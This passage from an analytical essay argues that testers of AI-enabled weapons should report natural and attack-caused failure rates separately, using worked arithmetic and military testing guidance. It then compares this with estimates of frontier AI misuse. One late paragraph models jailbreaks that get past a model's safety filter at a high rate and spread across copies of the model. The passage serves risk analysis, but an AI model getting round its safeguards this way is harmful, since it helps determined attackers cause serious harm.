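Richard and colleagues distinguish the testers' work from the decision to approve or reject the weapon. That decision usually belongs to an authority outside the test organisation, which also considers operational need, cost and schedule. The official can't accept the risk of natural failures without also accepting the risk of attack-caused ones, because troops who carry the weapon into battle are exposed to both.

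Some sources treat an attack as one of the ways a system can fail and assess it along with other risks, though the passages cited here don't call for a single number. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists adversarial threats as one external cause of risk to assess among others. The National Academies define "AI corruption" to include deliberate and unintentional causes, from a break-in at a server to heavy rain on a sensor. They also quote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, under which the chief of operational testing evaluates weapons in realistic conditions "including potential adversary action". The evaluation is meant to provide enough confidence that the probability and consequences of failures are as small as possible.

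A single number is useful for comparing designs. Suppose design A is the system from the earlier example, while design B is harder to fool but makes more ordinary mistakes, with p(natural) of 0.002 and p(attacked) of 0.3:

| Share of uses under attack | Design A fails | Design B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| 20% | 10% | 6.2% |

Design A is better if the enemy attacks fewer than about 0.9% of uses, and design B is better above that. An official who picks A is therefore relying on a low value of a. Real designers face a similar trade-off. The National Academies' *A Research Agenda to Bridge Machine Learning and Safety Engineering* (2025) warns that a model built to cope with every change in conditions may be extremely conservative and therefore perform poorly.

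Separate limits can also allow too many failures in total. If one office allows a weapon to fail from natural causes in 1% of uses, and another allows it to fail from attacks in 1%, the weapon can fail in 2% of uses and still meet both limits.

### The case for two figures and a range

A merged rate of 0.005 could describe a weapon that fails once in 200 uses whatever the enemy does, or one that almost never fails unless it is attacked, when it fails half the time. A commander could plan around the first weapon, but the second might be excellent for guarding a depot at home and dangerous to rely on at the front. The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends certifying weapons for particular tasks, which an official can't do well from a figure that averages over all tasks.

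Reporting p(natural) and p(attacked) separately also keeps the results useful for longer. If intelligence officers revise their estimate of a, readers can quickly recalculate the total from the two figures, which they couldn't do from the old total alone.

Current guidance contains parts of this approach. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) requires an assessment to specify the condition it tests, such as adversarial inputs or a shift in the data, and the acceptable level of performance. *DoD Manual 5000.101* has separate procedures for operational tests, which examine whether a system is effective and suitable, and for live-fire tests, which must include data poisoning and evasion, meaning attempts to deceive the system. These procedures overlap, because operational testers must also consider survivability. Both documents require testing under attack, but neither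 requirement specifies a range for *a*.

A proposal in the National Academies' research agenda comes closest to such a range. It calls for benchmark data sets that divide a task into scenarios and quantify the possible harm in each. Researchers would then specify a range of probabilities for the scenarios and train a system whose risk, the product of harm and probability, stays below a tolerance across the whole range. The National Academies present this as a research goal, not a rule for approving weapons, but it could easily serve as one.

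With only two scenarios, attacked and not attacked, the failure rate rises steadily with a, so a system that meets the tolerance at the top of the range also meets it at every lower value. If the official will accept a 1% failure rate, the example system passes as long as the enemy attacks fewer than about 2% of uses. If planners think a could reach 20%, the designers have to cut p(attacked) from 50% to about 5%, a target they may not be able to reach.

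Planners could take the range for a from their existing war-planning scenarios. *DoD Manual 5000.101* requires independent test data, which testers keep from the developer, to be based on existing scenarios such as defence planning scenarios. This is meant to make the test data realistic, but a scenario that describes the enemy's forces and methods could also help planners estimate a. For example, they might assume that half the enemy's units have the camouflage, that those units use it on 40% of their vehicles and that the painted side is visible half the time. Multiplying these gives a = 10%. Varying each assumption within reason would give the range.

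The failure rate runs from about 0.0006 at 0.1% to about 0.1 at 20%, a range so wide that it may not help the official much. But reporting a single number would hide that uncertainty without reducing it.

The two positions are compatible if the official who approves the weapon does the merging. Testers report p(natural) and p(attacked), intelligence officers give a range for a, and the official calculates the combined risk and accepts it. This is better than asking testers for one number, because they have no special knowledge of the enemy's plans and would have to include an unstated guess in their results.

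The official should also record the value of a at which the approval no longer holds, just as a break-even attempt rate shows when an AI model exceeds its limit. The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends documenting the tolerance for risk before deployment, and Richard and colleagues propose naming an owner for uncertainty that testing can't remove and defining when the evidence expires. In the example, the official would have good reason to review the approval if troops reported that the enemy was attacking more than 2% of uses.

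Even so, the official may reasonably accept a weapon that fails often. The guidebook on autonomous systems describes a system that has not been tested in some conditions and is known to misbehave at times, but could save lives in an imminent operation. Whether to accept it depends partly on what the troops would use instead. If the existing weapon fails 8% of the time regardless of attacks, the new one fails less often as long as the enemy attacks fewer than about 16% of uses.

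### The comparison with frontier AI

The misuse product N × p × h has counterparts for most of these terms:

| | Weapon's recognition system | Misuse of a frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood of attack** | Share of uses under attack, a | Attempts per year, N |
| Who controls it | The enemy, and commanders who choose where to use the weapon | Would-be attackers, and developers who restrict access |
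| Data | Planning scenarios, then combat reports | Crime records for fraud and intrusion, almost nothing for epidemics |
| **Conditional failure** | Chance that an attacked system makes a mistake | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
| Who controls it | Designers and the enemy | Attackers, developers and the target's defenders |
| Data | Red-team tests | Trials with novices, benchmarks and red-team tests of safeguards |
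| **Harm** | Losses from a missed or wrong target | Deaths or money lost in a successful attack |
| Who controls it | The enemy, and commanders who limit what the weapon may do | Attackers, and the public services that respond |
| Data | Exercises and past battles | A few large cyber attacks, and models of epidemics |

Attackers target the weapon but use the frontier model as a tool. Better recognition usually makes the weapon fail less often, but a more capable general model can help attackers succeed more often, even if it never malfunctions. A misuse estimate therefore has to subtract what attackers could do without the model. It also has no natural failure rate, because fraud and bioterrorism are deliberate.

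The two sums also have different denominators, since the weapon's failure rate is per use and the misuse figure is per year. Dividing misuse by the number of uses would make almost any model look safe. If people hold a billion conversations a year with a model and it helps with one attempt that has a 2% chance of success, the chance of a catastrophe is two in 100 billion per conversation. Doubling the number of harmless conversations would halve that figure without reducing the expected harm. This is less of a problem for a weapon's per-use rate, because the mission determines how often troops use the weapon and each failure matters to them.

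Attackers can target a frontier model's safeguards, however, just as they can target the weapon. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests in plain language and 40% of those that use a jailbreak. If one dangerous request in ten uses a jailbreak, the mixture formula gives an overall miss rate of 4.9%. But the people most determined to do harm are probably also the most likely to look for a jailbreak, and for them the miss rate is close to 40%. A developer who used 4.9% in a calculation about bioterrorism could understate the risk by a factor of eight. A jailbreak that works on one copy of a model will also probably work on every copy with the same safeguards, just as one attack can work on a whole fleet of weapons.

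Military planners can estimate a for a specific war. They know which army they may face, roughly what equipment it has and what it would gain by deceiving the weapon. The estimate assumes the war happens, so a = 20% means that 20% of uses in that war involve manipulation, and planners don't have to estimate how likely the war is. Once fighting starts, they can check the estimate. If investigators find signs of manipulation in 12 of the first 400 engagements, a is about 3%, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.5% to 5%. Any manipulation they missed would raise these figures.

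Peacetime misuse of AI has no such scenario. Planners have no identified enemy whose forces they can count, and the risk in an ordinary year depends on whether anyone tries. Merging is still useful for fraud and intrusion, where attempts are frequent enough to expose a wrong forecast quickly. For an engineered epidemic, planners could write a scenario in which someone makes an attempt, but they could not learn from it how often to expect one.
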